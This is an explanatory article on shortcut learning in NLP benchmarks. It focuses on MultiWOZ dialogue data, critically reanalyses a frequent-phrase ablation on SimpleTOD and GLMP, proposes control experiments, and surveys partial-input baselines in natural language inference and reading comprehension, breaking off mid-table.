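# Shortcut learning and data artifacts in language benchmarks: what training on frequent phrases alone reveals

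## Benchmarks, shortcuts and the MultiWOZ dialogues

Shortcut learning happens when a model gets right answers by a rule that has little to do with the skill its trainers wanted it to learn. Researchers have documented it in commonsense reasoning, argument analysis and answering questions about pictures, among other tasks. In *Robust Task-Oriented Dialogue Generation with Contrastive Pre-training and Adversarial Filtering*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) extended this research to task-oriented dialogue, in which a system consults a database to help a user do something, such as book a hotel. They trained two such systems on conversations from MultiWOZ, a large and popular collection of typed exchanges about hotels, trains and restaurants in Cambridge. When they removed everything from the training conversations except frequent phrases like "I need to", the systems' scores hardly fell.

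### How a cue raises a score

A benchmark is a set of problems with known answers and a metric for scoring a model's answers. Its makers usually collect all the problems together, then divide them at random into a larger training set and a smaller test set. Researchers train a model on the first and score it on the second. Because both sets come from the same source, the test is *in-distribution*; a test on problems from another source is *out-of-distribution*. Random division helps researchers detect a model that has merely memorised the training answers, since it will fail on new problems, but not one that relies on a pattern running through the whole collection.

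The usual example of shortcut learning comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model receives two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Yang and colleagues recount that in the benchmark datasets for this task, the word "not" often occurs in pairs labeled "contradiction", and that models trained on those datasets tend to answer "contradiction" when a pair contains "not", even when the first sentence entails the second. For example, a model that follows this rule would label "The man is awake" and "The man is not asleep" a contradiction, although the first entails the second.

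In an invented test set of 900 pairs, each of the three labels applies to 300 pairs. The word "not" appears in 150 pairs, of which 120 are contradictions and the other 30 are split evenly between the other two labels. A program that always answers "entailment" gets 300 right, or 33%. If it instead answers "contradiction" whenever "not" appears, it gets 120 + 285 = 405 right, or 45%. It gains about twelve percentage points without comparing the two sentences in any pair. On a second set of the same size and label balance, where "not" appears in 50 pairs under each label, the modified program gets 50 + 250 = 300 right, the same as always answering "entailment".

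The surplus of "not" among the contradictions is a *data artifact*, a regularity that comes from how people made the dataset and that predicts the answer without the skill being tested. It creates a *spurious correlation* between word and label, one that holds in the dataset but does not justify the answer. A model that follows the rule "if 'not', then contradiction" is using a *shortcut*. Yang and colleagues use "artifacts", "biases", "cues" and "shortcuts" interchangeably. This is usually harmless, but a model may not rely on an artifact in its dataset, so finding the artifact does not show that the model uses it.

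### How MultiWOZ came about

*MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) describes a set of 10,438 dialogues meant to be natural conversations between a tourist and a clerk at an information centre. The dialogues came from 1,249 crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. The workers followed the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which one worker plays the user and another, the "wizard", plays the machine.

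Each conversation starts from a goal that a program generates at random from the attributes in the database, such as hotel type, area and price range. The goal may also include a booking. Fixed rules turn it into English instructions, which appear on the user's screen bit by bit. In one example, the instructions are to look for "a place to stay" with free wifi and four stars, and to book it for three people and five nights from Monday. They include the sentence "Make sure you get the reference number". Some goals start with a request for something the database lacks, so the user has to change course midway.

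The user types a message. The wizard enters the request in a web form, which queries the database, then reads the matching entries and either writes a reply or asks for more detail. The form entries also serve as a record of what the user wants so far. More than two people can contribute to a single conversation if each newcomer first reads what the others have written.

The original description lists seven domains: attractions, hotels, restaurants, taxis, trains, hospital and police. *MultiWOZ 2.2* (Zang, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) adds buses as an eighth, though the training set has only five dialogues about them. Budzianowski and colleagues split the collection at random, with about 1,000 dialogues each for testing and development. Those two sets contain only fully successful conversations.

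When a worker's instruction is "You are looking for a place to stay", the quickest message to type is "I am looking for a place to stay", and the next worker with a hotel goal gets the same instruction. The rules that generate the goals produce few phrasings. *MultiWOZ 2.3* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2020) prints the goal of another dialogue, which repeats the place to stay, "Once you find the hotel" and the reference number, with only the details changed. It would be surprising if workers hadn't copied the wording, but this is an inference from the set-up, not a measurement.

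In *Where is the context?*, Mosig, Vlasov and Nichol (2020) trained models to predict the system's next action, then cut the history available to them from ten events to two, roughly the user's last message and the system action before it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the test scores fell by at most 0.04, and in some set-ups not at all. The dialogues therefore rarely require anyone to remember much. Mosig and colleagues suspect this is because workers who only pretend to want a hotel don't care about the answer and want to be done. The experiment shows that the dialogues are simple but doesn't establish why.

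*MultiWOZ 2.1* (Eric, Goel and colleagues, 2019) reports counts of the labels that describe what each message does, and these show some of the repetition. The system's most common act is asking whether the user needs anything else, which occurs 13,769 times, or more than once per conversation on average. Users' messages have 10,493 thank-you labels, almost exactly one per conversation on average, though this figure is approximate because software assigned the user labels by rules of thumb.

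The set of possible answers is also small. In the corrected training set, the same paper lists 89 different values for hotel names, seven for hotel areas and five for restaurant price ranges. Some values also appear more often than others. Qian, Beirami and colleagues (2021) warn in *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ* that memorised names may go unnoticed because the test set has a similar imbalance.

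The training part of MultiWOZ has 23,689 distinct words, about twice as many as the next richest of the six dialogue datasets with which Budzianowski and colleagues compare it. This is good evidence that the dialogues aren't copies of one conversation, but weaker evidence against stock phrases. MultiWOZ also has about six times as many words in total as that runner-up, and longer texts accumulate rare words. A dataset can have a large vocabulary and still contain only a handful of ways to begin a request.

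### Five versions of the labels

Wizards who fill in a form while chatting make mistakes, and other groups have been correcting them ever since:

- **2.0 (2018)** is the original release with full labels.
- **2.1 (2019):** Eric and colleagues had new workers go over the record of the user's wishes, and changed over 32% of those annotations across 40% of the turns. Typical faults were values in the wrong field, values entered a turn late, and misspellings.
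- **2.2 (2020):** Zang and colleagues fixed further errors in 17.3% of the utterances, among them values that nobody had mentioned, and marked where in the text many of the values occur.
- **2.3 (2020):** Han and colleagues corrected the labels for what each message does, brought the record of the user's wishes into line with them, and noted what expressions such as "the same area" refer back to.
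- **2.4 (2021):** Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz (2021), in *MultiWOZ 2.4*, cleaned the development and test parts only, changing the record in more than 41% of their turns. They left the training labels as in 2.1, partly to encourage methods that cope with noise.

These repairs change scores considerably. In the comparison by Ye and colleagues, TRADE, a well-known model for tracking what the user wants, scores 48.62% on version 2.0, 45.60% on 2.1 and 55.05% on 2.4. A MultiWOZ score is therefore hard to interpret without a version number.

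The repairs barely changed the conversations themselves. Eric and colleagues edited 146 utterances in the whole collection to make names match the database, and Zang and colleagues tried to leave the text unchanged to keep it natural. Correcting wrong labels does not remove artifacts, so whatever stock phrases the workers typed are still in version 2.4 and in version 2.2, which Yang and colleagues used.

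### Two tasks and three metrics

Two of the several tasks people run on MultiWOZ matter here. *Dialogue state tracking* means recording after each turn what the user has asked for, as slot-value pairs such as hotel-area = north. *Reply generation* means writing the system's next message, given the conversation and the database. The two tasks have different metrics, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

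An invented two-turn conversation is enough to work through all three. The user first asks for a cheap hotel in the north, and the human wizard answers, "Elm House is a nice place in the north." The user then asks for a two-night booking from Friday and the postcode, and the wizard answers, "Your booking is complete and the postcode is CB41AA."

**Joint goal accuracy**, a metric for state tracking, is the share of turns on which every slot and value is right. After the first turn the correct state is price = cheap and area = north; after the second it also has nights = 2 and day = Friday. This example leaves out the name Elm House because MultiWOZ's annotators disagreed about whether to include values that the system had proposed. If a tracker gets the first turn right but records Saturday instead of Friday on the second, one turn of two is fully correct and joint goal accuracy is 50%. The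 metric is deliberately strict. The test dialogues cover five domains with 30 slots in all, most of them empty at any moment, so counting individual slots across the two turns would give the same tracker 59 of 60 right, or 98%.

**Entity F1** belongs to reply generation. An entity is a value from the database that the reply must contain, such as a hotel's name, an area or a postcode. The wizard's two replies contain three: Elm House, north and CB41AA. Suppose that a system writes "Oak House is a nice place in the north" and then "Your booking is complete and the reference number is ready". Its replies contain two entities, Oak House and north, and only the second is right. Precision, the share of its entities that are correct, is 1/2. Recall, the share of the required entities that it produced, is 1/3. F1 is their harmonic mean:

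$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{3}} = 0.4$$

**BLEU** measures the overlap in wording between the system's reply and the wizard's. It takes the runs of one, two, three and four consecutive words in the system's replies (n-grams, for n from 1 to 4) and finds what share of each kind also occurs in the matching human reply. Then it takes the geometric mean of the four shares, with a penalty for output that is too short. Here the system has written 19 words, one more than the wizard, so there is no penalty. The shares, over both replies together, are 15/19, 12/17, 10/15 and 8/13, which gives

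$$\left(\tfrac{15}{19} \times \tfrac{12}{17} \times \tfrac{10}{15} \times \tfrac{8}{13}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.69,$$

or 69 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. So a system that names the wrong hotel and forgets the postcode still gets a splendid BLEU score, because the sentences around the errors are the expected ones. Real systems score much lower, since there are many good ways to phrase a reply; the baseline of Budzianowski and colleagues reached about 19. But the direction of the effect is the same. If wizards answer in stock phrases, a system can pick up a fair amount of BLEU by producing stock phrases.

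### SimpleTOD and GLMP

The two systems that Yang and colleagues put through their test are research models of 2019 and 2020, small by later standards.

*Global-to-local Memory Pointer Networks for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Wu, Socher and Xiong, 2019) introduces GLMP, a model that combines a recurrent network, which processes text one word at a time, with a memory that holds the database entries and the words of the conversation. GLMP first writes a sketch of the reply with tags in place of the facts, such as "@poi is @distance away", then replaces each tag with an entry copied from the memory.

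*A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Hosseini-Asl, McCann and colleagues, 2020) introduces SimpleTOD, which is GPT-2 trained further on MultiWOZ. GPT-2 is a general language model that had already learned to predict the next word on a large body of text. Given the conversation so far, SimpleTOD generates the dialogue state, then (after a database query) the actions to take, and then a reply with placeholders. The actual names replace the placeholders at the end.

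Both designs produce the frame of the sentence and the names inside it in separate steps. BLEU depends mostly on the frame, and Entity F1 mostly on the names.

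## Training dialogue models on frequent phrases alone

Yang and colleagues ran a frequent-phrase ablation on the dialogue models SimpleTOD and GLMP. An ablation removes one part of a system or its data to find out how much that part contributes. In this case, "I need to find a moderately priced hotel" might be shortened to "I need to", which leaves out what the user wants. If a model scores nearly as well on the short version as on the long one, its score probably doesn't come from understanding what people ask for.

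The description of the experiment fills about a page. In the preprint, Yang and colleagues present it in section 3 and list it first among their contributions. In the version published in *Findings of EMNLP 2022*, they moved it to Appendix A and dropped it from the list, but kept it in the abstract. They call the experiments preliminary in both versions and use them to motivate the paper's main subject, a training method that makes models rely less on frequent phrases. This probably explains why the description is so brief, and the brevity causes most of the difficulties below.

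### From full turns to frequent phrases

The procedure has four steps:

1. Count the phrases in the training conversations and pick out the frequent ones.
2. Delete everything else from each dialogue history, which is the conversation up to the point where the system has to reply.
3. Train the model on the shortened histories.
4. Score its replies with Entity F1 and BLEU, and compare the results with those of the same model trained on full histories.

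A toy corpus of four user turns can illustrate the first two steps. Yang and colleagues don't specify their counting rule, so this example assumes that a word stays if it belongs to a trigram (three consecutive words) that occurs at least twice in the corpus. Trigrams are a reasonable guess because every frequent phrase that Yang and colleagues print has three words, and they use trigrams in the rest of the paper.

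| Full turn | Reduced turn |
|---|---|
| I need to find a moderately priced hotel | I need to |
| I need to book a table for two | I need to |
| I am looking for a cheap hotel | I am looking for a |
| I am looking for a train to Ely | I am looking for a |

The four turns contain 23 trigrams, 19 of them distinct. Only "I need to", "I am looking", "am looking for" and "looking for a" occur twice. Deleting everything else leaves only two distinct messages, and neither mentions a hotel, a table or a train. A model trained on the reduced turns can at best answer "I need to" with the reply that most often follows those words. If it gives the right reply to both users who typed them, the information must have come from somewhere else.

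If a fifth user types "Is there a cheap hotel with parking", the trigram "a cheap hotel" occurs twice and survives. The fifth turn shrinks to "a cheap hotel", so the only detail lost is the parking. The third turn, "I am looking for a cheap hotel", is now kept whole because every word in it belongs to a frequent trigram. How much content the procedure removes depends on how repetitive the corpus is and on the frequency cut-off. MultiWOZ is large and covers few subjects, so some phrases with content are probably frequent.

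### The scores

| Model | Training input | Entity F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleTOD | Full history | 35.80 | 20.20 |
| SimpleTOD | Frequent phrases only | 34.33 | 19.63 |
| SimpleTOD | *Share retained* | *95.9%* | *97.2%* |
| GLMP | Full history | 33.79 | 6.22 |
| GLMP | Frequent phrases only | 32.68 | 6.18 |
| GLMP | *Share retained* | *96.7%* | *99.4%* |

Each share is the lower score divided by the higher one, for example 34.33 / 35.80 ≈ 0.959. If a system's replies contain as many entities as the wizards' replies, precision and recall are equal, and entity F1 is the percentage of entities the system gets right. SimpleTOD would then get about 36% of entities right when trained on full histories and about 34% when trained on frequent phrases.

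Whether a loss of 1.47 points is small depends on the comparison. Yang and colleagues also tested two other systems, trained on full histories, on the same test set. DF-Net, a more recent design than GLMP, scored 35.73, and Mem2Seq, an older one, scored 23.42. SimpleTOD's loss from the reduced training input is much smaller than the gap between SimpleTOD and Mem2Seq, but about twenty times the gap between SimpleTOD and DF-Net. Even when trained on "I need to" instead of everything the users typed, SimpleTOD has a higher F1 than GLMP does with the complete history, so it would rank above GLMP on a leaderboard that listed only these scores.

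The table has no standard deviations, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary between training runs with different random seeds. Yang and colleagues report running all their experiments five times. The full-input scores in the ablation match their main results to the second decimal, so they are presumably five-run averages on MultiWOZ 2.2. The frequent-phrase scores may be averages too, but the paper doesn't confirm this for the table.

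The preprint offers a rough substitute. Yang and colleagues give standard deviations there for the same two models on several other tests. For F1 they run from 0.08 to 0.81 for SimpleTOD and from 0.19 to 0.47 for GLMP. Suppose that the standard deviation in the ablation is 0.5 and that all the scores are averages of five runs. The standard error of a difference between two such scores is then

$$0.5 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 0.32,$$

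which makes SimpleTOD's loss of 1.47 points about four and a half standard errors, and GLMP's loss of 1.11 points about three and a half. Both are probably real. In other words, the deleted words did help a little with naming the right entities. GLMP's loss of 0.04 BLEU is smaller than any of its BLEU standard deviations in the preprint, so it could easily be chance. SimpleTOD's loss of 0.57 BLEU is harder to call. All of this is approximate, since the models score much lower on those other tests and their results may vary by a different amount on the original one.

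### What the authors conclude

Yang and colleagues checked the frequent phrases by hand and judged that 87% of them carry little meaning. Most of these, including "That is all", "I don't care" and "I would like", consist of function words. From this and the scores, they conclude that frequent phrases in MultiWOZ correlate strongly with particular entities and replies, and that the models got their results by learning to exploit this correlation rather than by really understanding language. They expect such models to do badly on conversations from a different source.

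They also suggest that task-oriented dialogue might be especially prone to this because its language varies less than that of open-ended conversation, which they left for later work. Wizard-of-Oz collection confines the two speakers to a few narrow subjects, such as booking a restaurant.

Part of the conclusion doesn't depend on frequent phrases at all. If a model can reach an F1 of 34 without the words "moderately priced hotel", then an F1 of 36 is poor evidence that a model has understood those words. Anyone who uses Entity F1 on MultiWOZ to choose a system should care about this, whatever the explanation turns out to be. (It does require that the words were missing from the test conversations too, and that the model couldn't get the same information from some other part of its input.)

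The claim that the phrases are *shortcuts* needs more support. The phrases that Yang and colleagues print carry little meaning on their own, but some have a clear function in conversation. A user who says "That is all" has finished, and a human clerk who responded by saying goodbye wouldn't be exploiting a quirk of the data. A user who says "I don't care" is answering a question, perhaps about the area or the price range, so the clerk can stop asking.

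*Less is More* (2023), a study of spurious correlations in open-domain dialogue, defines a correlation between a reply and an earlier utterance as spurious if the utterance does not directly result in the reply. By this definition, the link between "That is all" and a farewell is sound. The link Yang and colleagues also report between "I need to" and the town of Cambridge is much more likely to be spurious. The two links also affect different metrics. Learning when to say goodbye raises BLEU, perhaps legitimately, but it doesn't help a system find a postcode. The retained F1 is therefore stronger evidence of shortcuts than the retained BLEU.

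Yang and colleagues partly concede the point in their discussion of limitations. Their training method, which discourages reliance on frequent phrases, slightly lowers scores on the original test set. They think this is mainly because discarding the phrases may also discard useful information. Scores on the original test set can't show whether that information helps only as a shortcut on this dataset or helps a model understand the speaker, as "That is all" helps a clerk.

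Even if a model can reach a given score from frequent phrases alone, the model trained on full histories may reach it another way. The ablation produces a new model, and two models can get the same score by different rules. *Less is More* cites work by Wang and colleagues (2021) for the similar point that models that rely on the features that matter may have much the same error on the same training data as models that rely on spurious ones.

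### Missing details

The biggest uncertainty is whether Yang and colleagues shortened the test conversations as well as the training conversations. In their abstract, they say they kept only frequent phrases "in the training examples", and they describe the table as a comparison of "two training settings". But in their introduction, they compare the models' performance on full and partial input, which suggests that the models received short histories in both training and testing.

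If the test histories were shortened, the score of 34.33 shows that a model can do that well without the deleted words in its history. If they were complete, the model had "moderately priced hotel" in its input when it wrote the reply, and a high score would instead be evidence that it didn't need the deleted words in training. SimpleTOD might have made some use of those words, because it is built on GPT-2, which had seen them many times in pretraining. GLMP had no such pretraining.

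The rest of the model's input also matters. Suppose the experimenters shortened SimpleTOD's training histories but left the dialogue states that follow them unchanged. The words "moderately priced hotel" would disappear from the history, but the state a few words later would still record that the user wants a hotel in the moderate price range. When SimpleTOD runs by itself, it has to produce the state from the history, which it can't do from "I need to". But if the experimenters supplied the correct state during the test, the deletion would barely affect the model, and the small drop in F1 would be expected.

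A similar leak is possible through the system's side of the conversation. Clerks tend to repeat what a customer asks for ("I have three moderately priced hotels"), so if the wizards' turns were left whole, they would often restate the content of a request one turn later. A dialogue history normally includes both speakers, so Yang and colleagues may have shortened both speakers' turns. But the phrases they print all sound like users, so they may have shortened only the users' turns.

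GLMP copies names from the database, so the entries must have been available to it in some form. In a later experiment on a dataset without a database, Yang and colleagues collect the entities that queries returned during each dialogue and treat them as that dialogue's records, to mimic the set-up of MultiWOZ. This suggests, but does not prove, that each MultiWOZ dialogue also came with its own small database. If most of that database's entries were the ones under discussion, GLMP could copy a hotel's name and often be right even though the history no longer mentioned a hotel.

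Yang and colleagues link to their source code, which is the first place to check these points. It should also contain the frequency cut-off, which the description of the ablation omits.

### How much text the frequent phrases cover

The paper states a cut-off for the training method, the top 10% of 3-grams by frequency, and Yang and colleagues may have used the same one in the ablation. Because frequent phrases are repeated so often, the top 10% of distinct phrases makes up much more than 10% of the text.

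Zipf's law gives a feel for how much more. In its simplest form, with an exponent of 1, it holds that the second most common item occurs half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. If a corpus had 100,000 distinct trigrams that followed this law exactly, the share of all trigram occurrences belonging to the top 10,000 would be

$$\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{10{,}000} 1/r}{\sum_{r=1}^{100{,}000} 1/r} \approx \frac{9.79}{12.09} \approx 0.81.$$

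So the top tenth would make up about 81% of occurrences. Real trigram counts are flatter. The most common trigrams don't dominate a text as the most common words do, and many trigrams occur only once or twice. With an exponent of 0.7 instead of 1, so that frequency falls off as $1/r^{0.7}$, the same calculation gives about 49%. Both figures are far above 10%, though neither was measured on MultiWOZ.

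The share of *words* that survive is higher still if the deletion works as in the toy corpus, because neighbouring trigrams overlap and a word stays if any trigram containing it is frequent. In the four turns above, 8 of the 23 trigram occurrences (35%) are frequent, but they preserve 16 of the 31 words (52%). On these assumptions, a MultiWOZ history reduced to only its frequent phrases could easily retain more than half its words, and the reduction of "I need to find a moderately priced hotel" to "I need to" would be unusually severe.

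The hand check may not rule this out. It found that 87% of the phrases carry little meaning, but the other 13% could be a lot of phrases. Ten percent of 100,000 trigrams is 10,000 phrases, and 13% of those is 1,300. Probably nobody read 10,000 trigrams for an appendix, so the list may have been much shorter, or Yang and colleagues may have checked a sample. They don't give the number of phrases, the number of judges, or the standard for "much" meaning. But even a list of 300 would leave 39 phrases with content. MultiWOZ has so few areas and price ranges that a few dozen phrases such as "a cheap restaurant", "in the centre" and "a train to" could express a large part of what the users want.

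The percentage of distinct phrases also doesn't show how often each phrase occurs. The phrases with content make up less than 13% of the surviving text if they are rarer than the others on the list, and more if they are more common. Printing a few whole conversations before and after the reduction would have been more informative than the percentage.

### How low the score could go

Dividing 34.33 by 35.80 and announcing that 96% of the score survives is only informative if a model with no useful input would score close to zero. Nobody expects that in a multiple-choice exam, where a student who guesses gets a quarter of the questions right. Entity F1 isn't multiple choice, but a system can still guess. Let $F_0$ be the F1 of a model trained and tested with an empty history. The share of the gain from the history that frequent phrases account for is then

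$$\frac{34.33 - F_0}{35.80 - F_0}.$$

With $F_0 = 0$, this is the familiar 96%. It would be 75% if $F_0$ were 30, and 18% if $F_0$ were 34. In the last case, the whole history would add 1.8 points of F1, mostly from the words that Yang and colleagues deleted.

A high $F_0$ is quite possible because of the imbalance among entities that Qian and colleagues warned about. Yang and colleagues found that the ten most frequent entities make up about 64% of all entity occurrences in the system's replies. A system that produced only those ten entities, and always got them right, would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 64%, for an F1 of 78. So a model could reach 36 without producing any rare entity. A model that guessed blindly among the ten would score far below 78. But once SimpleTOD has written a reply with a placeholder for an area, "centre" is a good guess, since it is the most frequent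 entity of all.

An F1 of 36 with the full input is low in absolute terms, partly because of the metric. If five hotels fit a request, a system that understands the request perfectly and recommends one of the five at random will match the wizard's choice only one time in five. Entity F1 therefore gives limited credit for reading the request, which limits how far the score can fall when the request is deleted. Perhaps SimpleTOD and GLMP score the same with and without the content because neither makes good use of it.

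That result would still reflect badly on the two systems, or at least on the metric, but it would have little to do with frequent phrases. "I need to" would just be what happened to remain in a part of the input that the model mostly ignores, rather than a cue the model had learned.

Other models do extract content from these conversations. On MultiWOZ 2.4, the state tracker TRADE gets the whole state right on more than half of the turns, which no model could do from "I need to" and "That is all". So models can learn to read requests from this data, at least when the metric depends on it. Yang and colleagues report only F1 and BLEU. Repeating the ablation on dialogue state tracking would be a useful check on the procedure. If joint goal accuracy barely fell, the obvious explanation would be that the "frequent phrases" still contained the areas, prices and days that users had asked for.

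### Controls that would separate the explanations

Yang and colleagues believe that the frequent phrases act as cues. Alternatively, the models may hardly use the history, or the reduced history may still contain a lot of content. All three explanations predict the results in the paper's table, but they make different predictions about a few experiments that the paper doesn't include.

The most useful of these is an **empty history**, which means retraining and testing the model with every word of the history deleted. This measures $F_0$ directly. The deletion has to include the user's latest message, because earlier messages matter little in MultiWOZ. *What Did You Say?* (2022) analyses each turn of version 2.4 and finds that over 85% either add nothing new to the dialogue state or have an update predictable from the current user turn alone. Under 4% require anything from before the most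 recent exchange. Those figures are about state tracking, and a reply may depend on more of the history, but a control that removed only the older turns would remove very little useful information.

SimpleTOD's input has markers at the start and end of each turn, so a history with the markers but no words still shows how many turns have passed. The model could use this to learn to open with a question and close with a goodbye, and so gain some BLEU score. The experimenter should run the control both with and without the markers.

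A second control would keep random phrases of the same total length from the same conversation. If frequency makes phrases good cues, random phrases should do worse. If they do just as well, the result should not be attributed to frequency. Random phrases also contain more content on average than frequent ones, so they should do at least as well if content drives the score.

It would also help to remove the 13% of phrases that the hand check didn't classify as nearly meaningless. This should be easy, since Yang and colleagues have already sorted the phrases. If F1 then stayed at about 34, leftover prices and areas couldn't explain it.

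For SimpleTOD's F1, the three explanations predict roughly the following:

| Training and test input | Frequent phrases act as cues | The model hardly uses the history | The reduced history still has content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty history | Well below 34 | About 34 | Well below 34 |
| Random phrases of equal length | Below 34 | About 34 | About 34 or higher |
| Only phrases without content | About 34 | About 34 | Well below 34 |

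All of these runs would have to hide the dialogue state and the system's turns, or at least hold them constant, because the model could otherwise recover the content from either. Each explanation may account for a few points of F1, in which case the controls would still show how much each contributes.

Another baseline, which requires no new neural network, would have SimpleTOD write its replies with placeholders. A program would then fill each placeholder with the most common entity of its kind in the training set, such as the most common hotel for every hotel name and "centre" for every area. If this baseline scored near 34, the skew in the entities would explain most of the result, and the model need not have learned to link particular phrases with particular names.

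Deleting the frequent phrases and training on the remaining words would also be informative. Yang and colleagues already create such text for their training method, which pairs the full sentence with a version that lacks the frequent phrase. Removing "I need to", for example, leaves "find a moderately priced hotel". They don't report how SimpleTOD or GLMP scores after training on the remaining words alone. If SimpleTOD again scored about 34, either part of the sentence would be enough to reach that score. The two parts might carry overlapping information, or the model might need neither, and comparing this result with the empty-history score would show which. If SimpleTOD scored well below 34, that would be good evidence that the frequent phrases contribute something the meaningful words don't.

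### Replications and related work

There is no known replication of the ablation, and no known later paper reruns it with the missing controls. This is weak evidence that none exists, since a replication of an appendix result could easily be overlooked in another paper's appendix. For now, the finding depends on two models, one dataset and four pairs of scores.

SimpleTOD and GLMP produced similar results despite having little in common as designs. *Less is More* argues that models built on large transformers, as SimpleTOD is and GLMP isn't, are particularly at risk from spurious correlations, because they have far more parameters than a small dialogue dataset can determine and can memorise the examples that contain spurious features. If that fully explained the result, SimpleTOD should have retained more of its score than GLMP did, but it retained slightly less. So the cause probably lies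 in the data, the metrics or the experimental set-up. But because both models went through the same set-up, a leak in it, such as a tiny database for each conversation, could have raised both scores.

*Less is More* also takes up open-domain dialogue, which Yang and colleagues left for later, but uses a different method that avoids some of the difficulties above. The researchers built a small evaluation set, CGDialog, from two public collections of conversations, ESConv and MSC, to represent what causes what in a dialogue, and evaluated two chat models, BlenderBot and DialoGPT, against it. This method starts from a judgment about which earlier utterances a reply responds to, so the experimenters don't have to treat a phrase as spurious merely because it is common. The study is not a replication, though, because the models, data and task are all different.

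Running the missing controls shouldn't take much compute. Yang and colleagues report that their system, which combines GPT-2 with a second pre-trained model, takes about a day to train on a single consumer graphics card. SimpleTOD is also a version of GPT-2, so five runs with an empty history would probably take about a week on the same card.

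## Removing parts of the input in other benchmarks

The frequent-phrase ablation belongs to a family of tests that use a *partial-input baseline*, a model trained and tested on only part of each input. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, give the recipe:

1. Decide which part of the input to use.
2. Reduce every example in the training set and the test set to that part.
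3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Test it on the reduced test set.

If the new model scores well using only part of the input, a model can solve the dataset, at least partly, in a way its makers didn't intend. A low score means only that this model found no usable pattern in that part. Other patterns may appear only in the whole input.

Steps 2 and 3 depend on each other. A model trained on whole examples and tested on reduced ones may fail because the text is unlike its training data rather than because information is missing, so it matters whether Yang and colleagues also shortened the test histories. Most other tests of this kind keep a natural unit, such as one sentence of a pair, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a frequency cut-off.

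### One sentence out of two

The best-known results come from SNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference. Crowd workers read a caption (the premise) and wrote three sentences (the hypotheses): one that the caption entails, one that it contradicts, and one that it leaves open. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It used only single words and pairs of adjacent words, yet labeled 67.0% of the test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more genres of text, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, where the most common label covers about 35%.

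"A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" contradicts some premises and not others, so nearly all of the classifier's advantage over guessing must come from the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses. Some of those habits may have come from the instructions. The SNLI guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a sentence entailed by one about dogs in a field, and Gururangan and colleagues found that "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailed hypotheses.

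A stronger classifier gains surprisingly little. Feng and colleagues repeated the test with BERT, a pre-trained language model, and got 70.10% from hypotheses alone and 88.28% from the full input. Full-input scores have since risen further, and *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (Aluguvelly, 2026) reports 93.12% on SNLI's validation set for RoBERTa-large, a larger model based on BERT. Models therefore gain about 20 points from the premise.

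Poliak and colleagues (2018) ran hypothesis-only models on ten inference datasets. They found the largest effects where people had written sentences specifically for the dataset, as in SNLI and MultiNLI, according to *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020). The same paper reports that Tsuchiya (2018) found no significant advantage for a hypothesis-only model on the SICK dataset.

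Replacing the crowd workers with a language model doesn't seem to help. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a BERT model trained only on SNLI hypotheses scored 72% on hypotheses written by SNLI's crowd workers and 88% on those written by GPT-4. Perhaps GPT-4 follows the crowd workers' strategies more consistently than they do, or perhaps it learned them from SNLI.

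Niven and Kao (2019) found a similar problem in argument reasoning, where a model has to identify the assumption that connects a reason to a claim. Models seemed competent at the task because they relied on spurious statistical cues.

### Reading tests without the question

Kaushik and Lipton (2018) applied the method to reading comprehension, training models on only the question or only the passage. These models did rather poorly on SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer is a span of words from a Wikipedia passage, which is a good sign for the dataset. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, later tested a large BERT model on ten reading comprehension datasets. When they deleted the whole question, the model's F1 score (here, word overlap with the right answer) on the first version of SQuAD fell from 91.5 to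 12.0, because the model could do little more than pick a span arbitrarily.

Multiple-choice tests were much more vulnerable to shortcuts. On MCTest, a set of stories with four options per question, the model answered 61.6% of questions correctly with the question deleted, compared with 87.8% when it was included. On SWAG, where the task is to choose the likeliest next event, it scored 62.1% given only the four options, compared with 85.4% on full examples. Random guessing would score 25% on both. Sugawara and colleagues suspect BERT had an unfair advantage on SWAG, because the language model that wrote the options was trained on a large collection of books that was also part of BERT's pretraining data.

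These scores come from a model trained on whole examples, so the experiment skipped step 3 and may understate the effect. When Sugawara and colleagues retrained on SWAG without the first sentence of each example, accuracy on examples missing that sentence rose from 71.7% to 74.9%.

### Removing kinds of words

The ablations most similar to the frequent-phrase ablation are in the same study. Sugawara and colleagues list twelve skills that reading might require and pair each with a deletion or distortion that should make the skill useless. To test whether questions require function words such as "the", "to" and "not", they removed every word on a standard list of function words from the passage and kept the content words. They also ran a test that removed the content words and kept the function words. In both tests, they left the question and any answer options intact and replaced each deleted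 word with a neutral marker.

They deliberately draw conclusions only from a model's successes. If even one model answers a question correctly both with and without function words, the question doesn't require them. If the model fails without them, the question may still not require them, because another model might succeed. This reasoning works when the model really solves the question, but some correct answers are lucky guesses, so the averages need to be compared with the score expected from guessing.

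With content words only, the model kept 89.2% of its original score on average over the ten datasets. With function words only, it kept about 51%. The second condition is the more relevant to MultiWOZ, since most of the frequent phrases there consist of function words. The five multiple-choice tests also have scores for an empty passage, in percent correct:

| Test | Full passage | Content words only | Function words only | Empty passage | Chance |
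|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 52.7 | 48.0 | 44.0 | 40.3 | 25 |
| MCTest | 87.8 | 80.3 | 32.2 | 32.5 | 25 |
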